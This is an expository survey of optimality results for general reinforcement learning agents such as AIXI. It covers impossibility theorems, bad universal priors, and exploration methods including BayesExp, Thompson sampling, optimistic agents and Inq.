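A weakly optimal agent may make infinitely many serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 1, another always gives 0, and γ is 0.9. An agent that knows this but still pulls the second lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a value gap of at least 0.1 at each of those steps, so it is not strongly optimal. But each mistake adds at most 1 to the sum of all the gaps, and the first million steps contain only 20 mistakes. The average gap is about 0.00002 by then and continues to fall, so this behaviour meets the weak standard.

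The value gap compares only future rewards, so an agent stuck in a trap meets both standards. The self-optimizing property is stricter because it requires the gap to tend to zero on every history, not just those the policy itself produces.

### The strong standard

Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for any computable discount function, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment. This holds even for incomputable policies.

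The proof starts with an environment μ in which the action "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0, so the best policy always goes up. A run of downs counts as long if it carries more than a quarter of the discount weight remaining at its start. That takes at least three downs in a row when γ = 0.9 and 29 when γ = 0.99.

At the start of a long run, the agent's value in μ is at most 3/4 · 1/2 = 3/8, so the gap is at least 1/8. If the agent made long runs infinitely often, the gap could not tend to zero. A strongly optimal agent therefore makes no long runs after some step T.

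Let ν be the same as μ until step T. After that, going down gives no reward at first, but completing a long run of downs raises the reward for going down to 1 forever. The agent never completes a long run after T, so it gets the same percepts in ν as in μ, and its value is at most 1/2. Always going down has a value of at least 3/4. With γ = 0.9, for example, the first two downs give a reward of 0 and all later ones give 1, for a value of 0.81. From step T on, the value gap is at least 1/4, so the agent is not strongly optimal.

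Lattimore and Hutter explain that strong optimality essentially forces an agent to stop exploring. Once it has stopped, the environment can change without the agent noticing.

Allowing the agent a small permanent gap does not help. Kim and Lee read the theorem as showing that, for any ε below 1/4, no deterministic policy can keep its long-run gap at or below ε in every environment. The argument above directly supports this only for ε below 1/8, because a long run gives an agent a gap of about 1/8 in μ, and an agent with a larger tolerance could keep making such runs. For AIXI, Orseau's construction rules out every ε below 1/2.

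### Computable policies

No computable deterministic policy meets even the weak standard, under any discounting. For each such policy π, the proof uses an environment that pays 1 if the agent's action differs from the one π would take on the same history, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows π earns nothing, while the informed agent earns 1 at every step, so the gap between them is always 1.

Because π is computable, a program for the environment can run π to find out which action not to reward. This fails for AIXI, since no program can compute its actions, but it works for any deterministic program that approximates AIXI.

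Lattimore and Hutter give reasons not to be too discouraged by this. The environment is about as complex as the policy it defeats, and a world that is not adversarial is unlikely to contain an environment matched so exactly to the policy. They add that if the environment is a learning agent, the policy and the environment could enter an endless race to become more complex. The proof also doesn't cover policies that use true random numbers, since no program can predict those. They leave open whether a computable policy with access to random numbers could be weakly optimal, but think it unlikely.

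### When the horizon grows with age

For some discount functions, no deterministic policy, even an incomputable one, can be weakly optimal. Lattimore and Hutter prove this when the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)). The weights from step t on add up to 1/t, and those from step 2t on add up to 1/(2t), so at every step t, half of the remaining weight lies at least t steps ahead.

Under some discount functions, an agent that must use up half of its remaining discount weight to discover a reward has to explore for as long as it has already lived. Under geometric discounting, the required time is the same at every age.

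| Age (t) | Steps that carry half the weight, γ = 0.9 | Share of life spent on them | Steps that carry half the weight, weights 1/(k(k + 1)) | Share of life spent on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 6.5% | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 7 | 0.7% | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 7 | 0.0007% | 1,000,000 | 50% |

The proof again uses the actions up and down. In μ, up gives reward 1/2 and down gives reward 1/4. Suppose the agent goes down from step t to step 2t. During the first half of this run, its value is below 7/16, which is at least 1/16 less than the best possible value. That half makes up a quarter of the first 2t steps, so the average gap over those steps is at least 1/64. If this happened infinitely often, the average gap could not tend to zero. A weakly optimal agent therefore never does this after some step T.

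In ν, if the agent goes down at every step from t to 2t, for some t after T, the reward for going down rises to 1 forever. The agent never does this, so its value is at most 1/2. Always going down earns a reward of 1/4 for half of the weight and 1 for the other half, for a value of about 5/8. The gap between the two values therefore stays at about 1/8 or more, and so does its average.

A growing horizon helps the Bayes-optimal agent in ergodic Markov decision processes, but hurts it when the class includes all computable environments, because in some of them the exploration needed to find a better reward grows as fast as the horizon.

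*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* reports a more general result from Lattimore's 2013 thesis, that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal if the effective horizon does not grow more slowly than the agent's age. The result applies to every discount function of the form 1/t^β with β > 1.

### An agent that succeeds on average

Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that, under geometric discounting, meets the weak standard with probability 1 in every deterministic computable environment.

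The agent uses a fixed list of all these environments. At each step it follows the optimal policy for the first environment on the list that fits everything it has seen. At step k it also starts a burst of exploration with probability 1/k. The burst lasts about log k steps, during which the agent chooses between its two actions by tossing a fair coin.

The proof has three parts.

1. **The model settles.** The agent drops an environment once it makes a wrong prediction, and never returns to it. It can never move past the true environment μ, which makes no wrong predictions. So from some step on, it always uses the same model ν. This may not be μ, but ν fits everything the agent ever sees.
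2. **The model is good enough.** Suppose the optimal policy for ν were clearly worse in μ than the best policy, often enough to keep the average gap above zero. Then bursts would start at such moments infinitely often. In each of them, the coin tosses have the same positive chance of matching the best policy for a whole effective horizon. Eventually they would match it, and the rewards would differ from what ν predicts. But ν never makes a wrong prediction, so the average gap of its optimal policy must tend to zero.
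3. **Exploration becomes rare.** In the first million steps, the agent expects to start about 14 bursts, which take up fewer than 200 steps in total. The share of time it spends exploring tends to zero, and so does the effect on the average gap.

The guarantee may take extremely long to have any effect. Suppose a mistaken model fails only when 30 coin tosses all come out right. Each exploration burst of at least 30 steps then has about a one in a billion chance of exposing it, and bursts reach that length only after about step four trillion. The expected number of bursts by step n grows like the logarithm of n, so it would take around e^(1,000,000,000) steps to reach a billion.

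The agent is also incomputable, because no program can list all the computable environments and nothing else. A program can list some smaller classes, such as Lattimore and Hutter's example of Markov decision processes with finitely many states, rational rewards and no randomness. A computer with a source of random numbers could run the agent for this class.

This agent cannot serve as the rival in Hutter's theorem on self-optimizing policies, because that rival would have to do well from the histories AIXI produces. The agent does well only if it chooses its own actions, since it relies on what it learns from its bursts of exploration. It would lack that information after a history in which AIXI had long since stopped exploring. Lattimore and Hutter expect that AIXI would become weakly optimal if it explored in similar bursts.

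### Two environments that look the same

The impossibility proofs, except the one about computable policies, use two environments, μ and ν, that the agent cannot tell apart given how it behaves. To do well in μ, the agent has to give up some form of exploration that loses reward, but in ν that exploration would have revealed something better.

| Result | What the agent gives up in μ | What it misses in ν | Value gap in ν | Policies covered |
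|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau | Unrewarded trips that last a whole horizon | Leaving home pays 1 | 1/2 | Bayes-optimal |
| No strong optimality | Runs of down that carry a quarter of the weight | Down pays 1 after such a run | At least 1/4 | Deterministic |
| No weak optimality, weights 1/(k(k + 1)) | Runs of down from step t to 2t | Down pays 1 after such a run | About 1/8 | Deterministic |

More computing power would not help, because all three results also cover incomputable policies. More data of the same kind would not help either, because both environments produce the same data as long as the agent keeps behaving the same way.

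Cohen and colleagues generalise this argument. If rewards in the true environment do not stay close to the maximum forever, a strongly optimal agent must try every computable policy infinitely often, for any number of steps, in any recognisable situation that keeps coming up. If it tried something only n times, it would miss the rewards in a computable environment that looks the same so far but gives maximal rewards forever after the next attempt.

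*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* stresses that Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility results hold only for deterministic policies. In the up/down example with γ = 0.9, an agent could go down with probability t^(−1/3) at each step t, independently of its past actions. This probability tends to zero, so the agent's value gap in μ does too. But the probability of three downs in a row starting at step t is about 1/t, and these probabilities have an infinite sum. With probability 1, the agent therefore goes down three times in a row infinitely often, so it would eventually find a better reward in ν, however late the step T after which ν offers it.

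Some randomised agents meet the strong standard in every computable environment, including Inq, which Cohen and colleagues describe as strongly optimal under geometric discounting. AIXI lacks this randomised exploration because it always takes an action with the highest value in its mixture.

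## How much does the choice of prior decide?

Orseau showed that under every universal prior, AIXI stops exploring too early in some computable environment. A badly chosen prior can make the failure much worse. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct universal priors under which AIXI need never explore and can be made to follow almost any policy, however poor. AIXI's optimality theorems hold for every universal prior, so they still apply to these agents.

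### What the optimality theorems guarantee

Hutter proved two of these theorems in 2002. A policy is *Pareto optimal* for a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. The Bayes-optimal agent is always Pareto optimal. Every environment has positive weight, so a policy that beat the agent in this way would have a higher weighted average, but the agent's average is already the highest possible.

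*Balanced Pareto optimality* also rules out cheap trades between environments. For every policy π,

Σ w(ν) · [V(AIξ, ν) − V(π, ν)] ≥ 0

If π does better than the Bayes-optimal policy in some environments, its weighted losses in the others are at least as large as its weighted gains. The commuter who always takes the train gains 0.03 over the Bayes-optimal commuter if the train is good and loses 0.21 if it is bad. With weights of 0.5, the weighted gain is 0.015 and the weighted loss is 0.105.

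The guarantee is weaker for complex environments. If π loses Δ in one environment λ and nowhere else, it can gain up to Δ · w(λ)/w(η) in another environment η. Under the standard universal prior, this ratio of weights is 1,024 if η is ten bits more complex than λ. A loss of 0.0005 in λ could then come with a gain of 0.512 in η.

Shane Legg and Hutter used the same weighted average in 2007 to measure intelligence, which they understand as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The *Legg–Hutter intelligence* of a policy is

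Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν) = V(π, ξ)

AIXI has the highest possible score by construction, provided the measure uses AIXI's own prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that a policy is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when it has the highest possible score, so the two guarantees are equivalent.

### The dogmatic prior

In their main construction, Leike and Hutter take any computable policy π and any universal mixture ξ, and define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever takes a different action, ν gives a reward of 0 from that step on. Their class includes every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, so it contains both ξ and ν.

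The *dogmatic prior* gives most of its weight to ν:

ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

This mixture is still universal because its ξ part gives every environment some weight. For ε = 0.01, the weights are 0.5 for ν and 0.005 for ξ. Only their ratio matters, so we can divide both by their sum to get 0.9901 and 0.0099.

The effect on the agent follows in three steps.

1. **The weights stay the same while the agent follows π.** On π, ν and ξ give every percept the same probability, so Bayes' rule never changes the ratio of their weights. After a million steps the agent is as sure as it was at the start that leaving π would be a disaster.
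2. **Following π has the same value in both parts.** Its value in ξ′ is therefore V(π, ξ | h).
3. **Any other action has a value of at most 0.0099.** It gives 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, and 0.9901 · 0 + 0.0099 · 1 = 0.0099. In general the limit is ε/(1 + ε), which is always less than ε.

So whenever the agent expects more than 0.01 from π, the next action of π is its only optimal action.

Suppose π always pulls the safe lever, which gives a reward of 0.6. The agent never tries the unknown lever, even if the ξ part of its prior assigns a probability close to 1 to that lever giving a reward of 1. If it does, the agent loses 0.4 at every step. A single pull would then reveal the error, because under ν no reward after a departure from π can be above 0. But the agent expects that pull to eliminate nearly all its future reward.

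The earlier agent, which gave the good world a weight of 0.1, started trying the unknown lever once γ exceeded 0.926. Greater patience does not make the dogmatic agent try it, because for any γ, always pulling the safe lever is worth 0.6 and leaving it is worth at most 0.0099.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the construction. Each environment gets a twin that behaves the same as long as the agent follows π and gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. A share 1 − ε of each environment's prior weight moves to its twin. This version also works for classes that do not contain their own mixture.

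### Predicting every third bit

Leike and Hutter apply the dogmatic prior to a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit and 0 for each wrong one. Suppose π gets every third bit right and the others wrong. Its average reward is 1/3, far more than 0.01, so AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior also gets only a third of the bits right, whereas tossing a coin would get half right.

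AIXI does learn in this task. On-policy convergence ensures that its forecasts of its own rewards become accurate, including the zeros for its wrong guesses. It keeps making those guesses because it expects that a different one would lose it the reward from all later bits.

An agent that cares only about its next reward escapes this problem. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI with a horizon of one step does succeed at sequence prediction. When π is about to guess wrong, this agent expects almost no reward from following it, and because it ignores later rewards, it has nothing to lose by guessing differently.

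The construction also depends on the mixture containing environments that can withhold reward forever. If the mixture contains only ergodic Markov decision processes and the effective horizon grows without limit, Hutter's theorem on self-optimizing policies applies whatever the weights, so no reweighting can make the agent dogmatic. An ergodic true environment is not enough to prevent dogmatism, because AIXI's mixture also contains environments with permanent punishments. A dogmatic prior can therefore keep AIXI on one lever, or in one loop of states, as long as the rewards there stay clearly above zero.

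### How far AIXI can copy another policy

AIXI stops following π if π's expected value falls below a small threshold ε, but the designer of the prior can choose ε. An agent with a lifetime of m steps can encounter only finitely many histories, so the designer can set ε below the lowest value that π has in ξ on any of them. AIXI then follows π for its whole life. Leike and Hutter conclude that with a finite lifetime, every policy is an AIXI policy for some universal prior.

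With discounting, AIXI only has to copy π for a limited number of steps to achieve nearly the same value. For γ = 0.9, the first 44 steps carry 99% of the weight, so if AIXI follows π for those steps, the values of the two policies differ by less than 0.01 in every environment, including uncomputable ones.

### The indifference prior

Another of Leike and Hutter's priors gives AIXI no preference between actions. It applies to an agent that lives for m steps and, in the simplest case, has two actions, 0 and 1.

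The prior comes from a universal machine U′ that reads the first m bits of every program as a key. If bit t of the key is 1, U′ flips the agent's binary action at step t. It then runs the rest of the program on an ordinary machine U with the altered actions. All 2^m keys have the same weight, so whatever the agent does, the first m altered actions are equally likely to be any sequence of m zeros and ones. The probabilities of the percepts in those steps therefore do not depend on the agent's choices.

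Every policy then has the same value in the mixture, so all of them are Bayes-optimal and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

This machine is easier to dismiss than a dogmatic one because it has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the result fails if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same. Leike and Hutter point out that the error bounds for prediction have a similar weakness over short periods.

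### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Leike and Hutter prove that every policy, including one that always does nothing, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Pareto optimality therefore cannot provide an objective standard in that class, even though it does not depend on the prior. Hutter had regarded it as a necessary condition for an optimal agent.

Suppose some policy π is not Pareto optimal. Then another policy π̃ does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. The two must choose different actions after some history h′ that both can produce. Consider an environment that

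- first reproduces the percepts of h′;
- then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the action of π;
- gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent takes any other action.

In this environment π does better than π̃, which contradicts the assumption. Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments" of π. A program for a buddy environment only has to store a finite history and a single action, so it exists even if π is incomputable.

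If the two policies first differ at step 11 and γ = 0.9, the difference in value is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the proof to policies that choose actions at random. The environments in the proof have finitely many hidden states, so Pareto optimality is also trivial in much smaller classes.

### Scoring AIXI with a different prior

Balanced Pareto optimality avoids this problem by weighting the environments, but which agents count as optimal then depends on the weights. Leike and Hutter show how much the weights can change an agent's Legg–Hutter intelligence.

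Some policy has the lowest possible score under a given mixture ξ. No computable policy reaches that minimum, but one can come as close as desired by storing enough of the lowest-scoring policy's early actions in a table. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI take the actions in this table. An AIXI built with one universal prior can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum under another universal prior.

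We can also keep AIXI the same and change the measure. Suppose an environment gives reward 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and reward 1 forever otherwise. If the measure gives this environment a weight of 0.99, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99.

In the other direction, any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores within ε of the maximum under some universal prior.

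### Short translators

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. An obvious response is to have AIXI use a natural machine instead, but it is hard to find a criterion that excludes the unnatural ones.

In his 2005 book, Hutter suggests requiring a short translator between the chosen machine and an ordinary reference machine U. Leike and Hutter consider this requirement in both directions and calculate upper bounds on the lengths of the translators.

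| Prior | Extra bits to run the bad machine on U | Extra bits to run U on the bad machine | Example for the last column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m | 100 bits for a lifetime of 100 |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up | 7 bits for ε = 0.01 |
| Gödel | K(U) + K(arithmetic) + a constant | 0 | 0 bits |

The requirement works against the indifference prior if the lifetime is long, but it does little against the dogmatic prior. Running U on the dogmatic machine takes only 7 extra bits. The translator in the other direction is also short if ε and the policy π are simple, and "always take action 0" is about as simple as a policy can be.

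An extra 7 bits raise the limit on a predictor's total squared error by at most 7 · ln 2, or about 4.9, but they can determine every action AIXI ever takes.

The last row, from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, concerns AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation to AIXI. AIXItl runs a program only if it has found a short proof that the program never overstates the value of its own policy. The Gödel machine adds to every program a check that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and outputs an impossibly high value if it finds one.

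If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine's outputs are the same as those of U, so no test based on outputs or translator lengths can distinguish the two machines. But arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl can never verify that a program is safe from this check, and it ends up with no programs to choose from.

Leike and Hutter's more general objection to the requirement is that a translator is short or long only relative to a reference machine, so someone still has to choose that machine.

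### Müller's search for a canonical machine

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to do without a reference machine by comparing all universal computers with one another. His example is a string s of a million random bits. On an ordinary computer, a random program outputs s with probability about 2^(−1,000,000). A "bad" computer outputs s if its input is 0, and if the input starts with 1, it runs the rest on the ordinary computer. It therefore outputs s with probability at least 1/2.

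Both computers are universal. The bad computer needs one extra bit to emulate the ordinary one, while the ordinary computer needs about a million bits to emulate the bad one. Müller's idea was that unnatural computers are hard to emulate.

To turn this into a probability for each computer, he defined a random walk. The walk starts at some universal computer U. Fixing a random bit as the start of U's input makes U behave like some other computer, and the walk moves to that one. The walk uses only bits that lead to universal computers. If the share of time spent at each computer converged, those shares would be natural weights for averaging over all the computers.

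Müller proved that no such stationary distribution exists. He constructed an infinite series of universal computers in which each leads to the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so the walk can drift along the series forever. He compares the series to a computer virus because each computer mostly emulates slightly modified copies of itself.

A second proof renames the output strings. A computable rule can exchange these strings one for one, and applying any such rule to the outputs of every universal computer gives the same set of computers, with the same pattern of emulation. A natural distribution would therefore have to give a string the same probability as every string it can be exchanged for. There are infinitely many of these, so every string would have probability zero.

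The method does work for some restricted sets of computers, but renaming the outputs of the computers in such a set produces another set that is equally natural. Müller argues that any other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail because of the same ambiguity. His theorems cover only his own construction, so they don't prove this wider claim.

Even a successful version of Müller's approach might not have helped AIXI much. His bad computer is hard to emulate because it contains a million random bits, but a dogmatic machine for a simple policy has no such random bits, so the ordinary machine can emulate it with a fairly short program.

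### Whether data can correct the prior

Another reply is that the initial choice matters less as evidence accumulates. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, describes this response to the same problem in prediction, where different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulates. *Realism about the external world* (2026) takes a related position for a theory based on such priors. The priors from any two universal machines stay within constant factors of each other, and only predictions that hold for every choice of machine count in this theory.

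The dogmatic prior shows why neither idea works for AIXI. The mixtures ξ and ξ′ also stay within constant factors of each other, but the best actions under them can be opposite at every step. Data make their forecasts agree only for the actions the agent takes. With a finite lifetime, AIXI can be made to follow any policy by some choice of universal prior, so no recommendation is shared by all universal priors.

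Genewein and colleagues defend the universal prior as mathematically motivated and not arbitrary. They acknowledge that the choice of machine, though often considered irrelevant in the limit, may matter in practice. They suggest a possible remedy, which is to collect as much data as possible from interesting sources and train an approximate universal predictor or agent on it.

Training data could produce a sensible starting point by replacing the prior. The same data would not help an agent that already has a dogmatic prior if the data are consistent with the agent's policy, because ν predicts them exactly as well as ξ does. The remedy therefore requires choosing training data instead of a machine.

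*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) accepts that a bad universal prior can stop AIXI from converging to optimal behaviour and suggests adding exploration to the agent.

### AIXI as a relative theory

In 2012 Hutter described AIXI as essentially uniquely defined and expected it to learn any learnable task, probably better than any other unbiased agent. The 2015 results, which he co-authored, are hard to reconcile with this description. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of universal machine, although it may still serve as a gold standard for AI. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds that the theory will remain relative until someone offers new arguments for AIXI's optimality.

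The results show that universality alone cannot guarantee good performance, so any guarantee needs a further assumption about the prior. They do not rule out that AIXI performs well under the priors people would actually choose.

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) goes further and regards any claim about the performance of software alone as subjective, because the behaviour of software depends on the machine that interprets it. He proposes a measure with no interpreter, which describes a task by its inputs and correct outputs, and a policy as a constraint on outputs. He argues that an agent should choose the "weakest" policy that fits the examples seen so far, meaning the one that rules out the fewest possibilities, because it is most likely to generalise to a wider task.

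His result assumes that all tasks are equally likely. He defends this by arguing that the environment does not favour some goals over others. The result also assumes a fixed vocabulary of statements for describing the tasks. A uniform distribution over tasks is still a prior, and changing the vocabulary changes which tasks it covers. The proposal removes the universal machine but still depends on similar choices.

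*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) calls weak asymptotic optimality the only known nontrivial, objective optimality criterion for general environments. Its definition does not include a prior. AIXI does not meet it, but some agents that add exploration to Bayesian planning do.

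## Can extra exploration close the gap?

AIXI can stay suboptimal forever because it learns only about the policy it follows, and that policy may stop producing new information. Several researchers have designed agents that also try actions AIXI would reject. These agents try other policies as part of their own, so on-policy convergence makes their forecasts about those policies accurate too.

The designs are easy to compare using the safe lever, which gives a reward of 0.6, and the unknown lever, which gives 1 in the good world and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9 and a weight of 0.1 on the good world, the Bayes-optimal agent never tries the unknown lever, so its value gap in that world stays at 0.4.

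### BayesExp: bursts of exploration

BayesExp, from Lattimore's 2013 thesis, switches between the Bayes-optimal policy and one that ignores reward and maximises *information gain*, the amount by which the agent's uncertainty about its environment shrinks. The *entropy* of the weights, Σ w(ν) · ln(1/w(ν)), measures this uncertainty and is zero when one environment has all the weight.

Aslanides and colleagues give the algorithm in roughly this form:

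1. Calculate the largest information gain the agent can expect from exploring.
2. If it exceeds a threshold εₜ, follow the information-seeking policy for one effective horizon, H(εₜ).
3. Otherwise, take the Bayes-optimal action.
4. Repeat with a threshold that falls towards zero.

In the lever example the entropy is 0.325, and one pull of the unknown lever would remove all of it. If the threshold is 1/√t, it drops below 0.325 at step 10, and the agent explores for 11 steps, though it learns nothing more after its first pull of the unknown lever. After exploring, it uses the better lever, and its value gap is zero.

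BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, this requires H(εₜ)/εₜ, the effective horizon divided by the threshold, to grow more slowly than the agent's age t. Suitable thresholds exist whenever the effective horizon itself grows more slowly than t.

The reason for the condition is that the agent has only a limited amount to learn. If its initial entropy is 1, it cannot expect to gain more than 1 in total. Every burst up to step t has an expected gain of at least εₜ, so the agent expects at most 1/εₜ bursts by then. With γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 1/√t, this gives the following limits:

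| Step | Threshold | Most bursts expected so far | Longest burst | Largest expected share of time exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 44 steps | 44% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 66 steps | 6.6% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 88 steps | 0.9% |

These numbers are the agent's own expectations. In the true environment μ, they can be up to 1/w(μ) times as large, but the share of time still tends to zero.

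*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) combines the Bayes-optimal policy with an exploring policy to limit the number of steps with a large value gap. The bound on this number is minimax, so no algorithm can have a better worst case, and the agent does better when the environment is easier than the worst case.

### Thompson sampling: act on one hypothesis at a time

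William Thompson proposed the idea behind Thompson sampling in 1933 for problems like the two levers. Leike and colleagues adapted it to general environments:

1. Draw one environment ρ at random, with probability equal to its current weight.
2. Follow the optimal policy for ρ for one effective horizon, H(εₜ), where εₜ falls towards zero.
3. Update the weights and draw again.

In the lever example, the agent draws the good world with probability 0.1 and then pulls the unknown lever. Otherwise it pulls the safe lever, which leaves the weights unchanged. With a fixed horizon of 29 steps, it makes nine safe draws on average, lasting 261 steps, before it first tries the unknown lever. If the world is bad, it keeps pulling the worthless lever for the full 29 steps because it is committed to the hypothesis it drew. It loses 17.4 in reward this way, although a single pull, which loses 0.6, would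 have been enough to show that the world is bad.

Leike and colleagues prove that for every environment μ in any countable class,

E[gap(t)] → 0 as t → ∞

An agent is *asymptotically optimal in mean* if its value gap at a given time, averaged over all possible histories, tends to zero as time passes. Equivalently, the probability of a gap above any fixed size tends to zero. The weak standard instead averages the gap over time within a single history. In general, neither standard implies the other.

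Aslanides and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, but Leike and colleagues prove only convergence in mean and leave open whether it meets the weak standard. Catt also lists it as optimal in mean in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

### Why Thompson sampling works

If the agent follows the optimal policy for a hypothesis that overestimates reward, it receives less than predicted, which exposes the error. A hypothesis that underestimates reward may never be exposed this way, because the agent's rewards can match its predictions exactly. But the agent also samples better hypotheses from time to time, and the rewards from acting on them refute the pessimistic one.

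The proof makes this precise in four steps.

1. **The weights settle.** With probability 1 each environment's weight converges, and the weight of the truth stays above zero. Eventually a finite set of environments carries nearly all the weight, and each of them always keeps at least some positive weight w_min.
2. **The remaining environments agree with the truth about the agent's own future.** This is on-policy convergence again. With high probability, a freshly drawn ρ and the true environment μ give almost the same forecasts for the Thompson sampling policy.
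3. **They also agree about each other's optimal policies.** The agent follows the optimal policy of any environment in the finite set for two draws in a row with probability at least w_min². If ρ and μ differed by d about that policy, their forecasts for the agent's overall behaviour would differ by at least w_min² · d. Since the overall difference is tiny, d must be small too.
4. **The drawn policy is therefore nearly optimal.** Let β be a small number that limits the disagreement. Then

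   V(AIμ, μ) < V(AIμ, ρ) + 3β ≤ V(AIρ, ρ) + 3β < V(AIρ, μ) + 6β

   The middle step holds because AIρ is the best agent in ρ.

The probability that all these steps hold approaches 1, so the value gap tends to zero in probability. Since the gap can never exceed 1, its mean also tends to zero.

The proof gives no rate because its first two steps rely on convergence theorems that do not say how long convergence takes. Even w_min depends on the history. If w_min is 0.01, a value gap below 0.06 requires two environments' predictions of the agent's future to match to within 0.000002. Leike and colleagues think concrete rates are probably impossible for such large classes.

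They also show why convergence in mean is not enough for the strong standard. Suppose an agent can stay home for a reward of 1/2 per step, or walk two steps without reward to a gate. In environment νₖ the gate opens after step k and leads to a higher reward, but in the true environment it never opens.

The agent must keep checking the gate, because some νₖ always remains possible. When γ = 0.9, the best action after the first step of each walk is to turn back, which has a value of 0.45. But the agent is committed to reaching the gate, and continuing has a value of at most 0.405. Its value gap is therefore at least 0.045 infinitely often, although these walks become less and less likely.

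### Optimistic agents: believe the best hypothesis

Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, use optimism to make an agent explore. From a set M of hypotheses, their agent picks the policy with the highest value under whichever hypothesis is most favourable:

π° = arg max_π max_{ν ∈ M} V(π, ν | h)

The simplest case is a class of N deterministic environments that includes the true one. The agent discards every environment whose predictions have been wrong, then plans using the remaining environment with the highest value. The true environment is never discarded, so this value is at least as high as the informed agent's. If the agent receives the rewards predicted by the environment it chose, it does at least as well as the informed agent. Otherwise, it discards that environment, which can happen at most N − 1 times. The number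 of errors is therefore at most proportional to N.

This agent is deterministic, yet its value gap disappears. This result does not contradict Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility theorem. The theorem's proof relies on an environment in which a better reward appears after the agent has stopped exploring, however late that is, and a finite class cannot contain such an environment for every time at which the agent might stop.

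When chance plays a role, a single surprising percept can't refute an environment, so the agent discards any environment that gives the history less than z times the probability that the best one gives it. The agent could discard the true environment through bad luck, but the supermartingale argument limits the chance of this to z · (N − 1). For N = 11 and z = 0.001, that chance is at most 1%. For infinite classes, the agent adds new environments gradually, and its error bound depends on how fast it adds them.

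The number of environments can be very large even when the world has a simple structure. Suppose 20 separate features of the world each follow one of two possible laws. That gives 40 laws but about a million (2²⁰) environments. For deterministic classes built from laws in this way, Sunehag and Hutter prove error bounds proportional to the number of laws.

They also identify when AIXI itself would succeed. Suppose that, from some time on, the mixture ξ promises at least as much as the informed agent can get in μ. Then for any small ε, eventually

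V(AIξ, μ | h) ≥ V(AIξ, ξ | h) − ε ≥ V(AIμ, μ | h) − ε

The first inequality is on-policy convergence, and the second is the assumption of optimism. In the lever example, the assumption fails because the value is only 0.6 under the mixture but 1 in the good world. An agent can satisfy the assumption more easily by using several mixtures with different priors and acting on the one with the highest value. If a second prior gives the good world a weight of 0.9, trying the unknown lever has a value of 0.954 under that prior, and the agent tries it immediately.

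#### Is optimism rational?

An agent that satisfies the classical axioms of rational choice must be Bayesian. One of these axioms requires an agent that accepts one side of a bet to reject the other, unless it is indifferent. Sunehag and Hutter relax this axiom so that the agent must accept at least one side of every bet but may be willing to accept either. Their reason is that an agent sometimes sees the outcome of a bet only if it takes the bet, and what it learns can raise its later earnings.

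They still consider BayesExp irrational, because it sometimes explores for information alone. Suppose one option returns between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8. The first is more uncertain, so an information-seeking agent may try it, even though its best case is worse than the other's worst case. Neither an optimist nor Thompson sampling would ever choose it, because no hypothesis makes it optimal. But an optimist might choose an option that returns between 0.2 and 0.85, while a Bayesian with uniform beliefs would prefer the one between 0.7 and 0.8.

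### Inq: a fresh random choice at every step

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, the first agent proved to achieve strong asymptotic optimality in all computable environments, including those that involve chance.

Inq explores by means of *expeditions*. An m-step expedition is the plan that maximises expected information gain over m steps. At every step Inq considers expeditions of every length, including ones that could have begun up to m − 1 steps earlier. It takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

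min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)), η · G }

Here G is the information gain expected from the whole expedition when it began, and η is a constant. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. With the remaining probability, Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action.

In the lever example with η = 1, the one-step expedition to the unknown lever has probability 0.325 at every step until the agent tries that lever. After that, new expeditions would reveal nothing, and exploration dies out as the earlier ones end.

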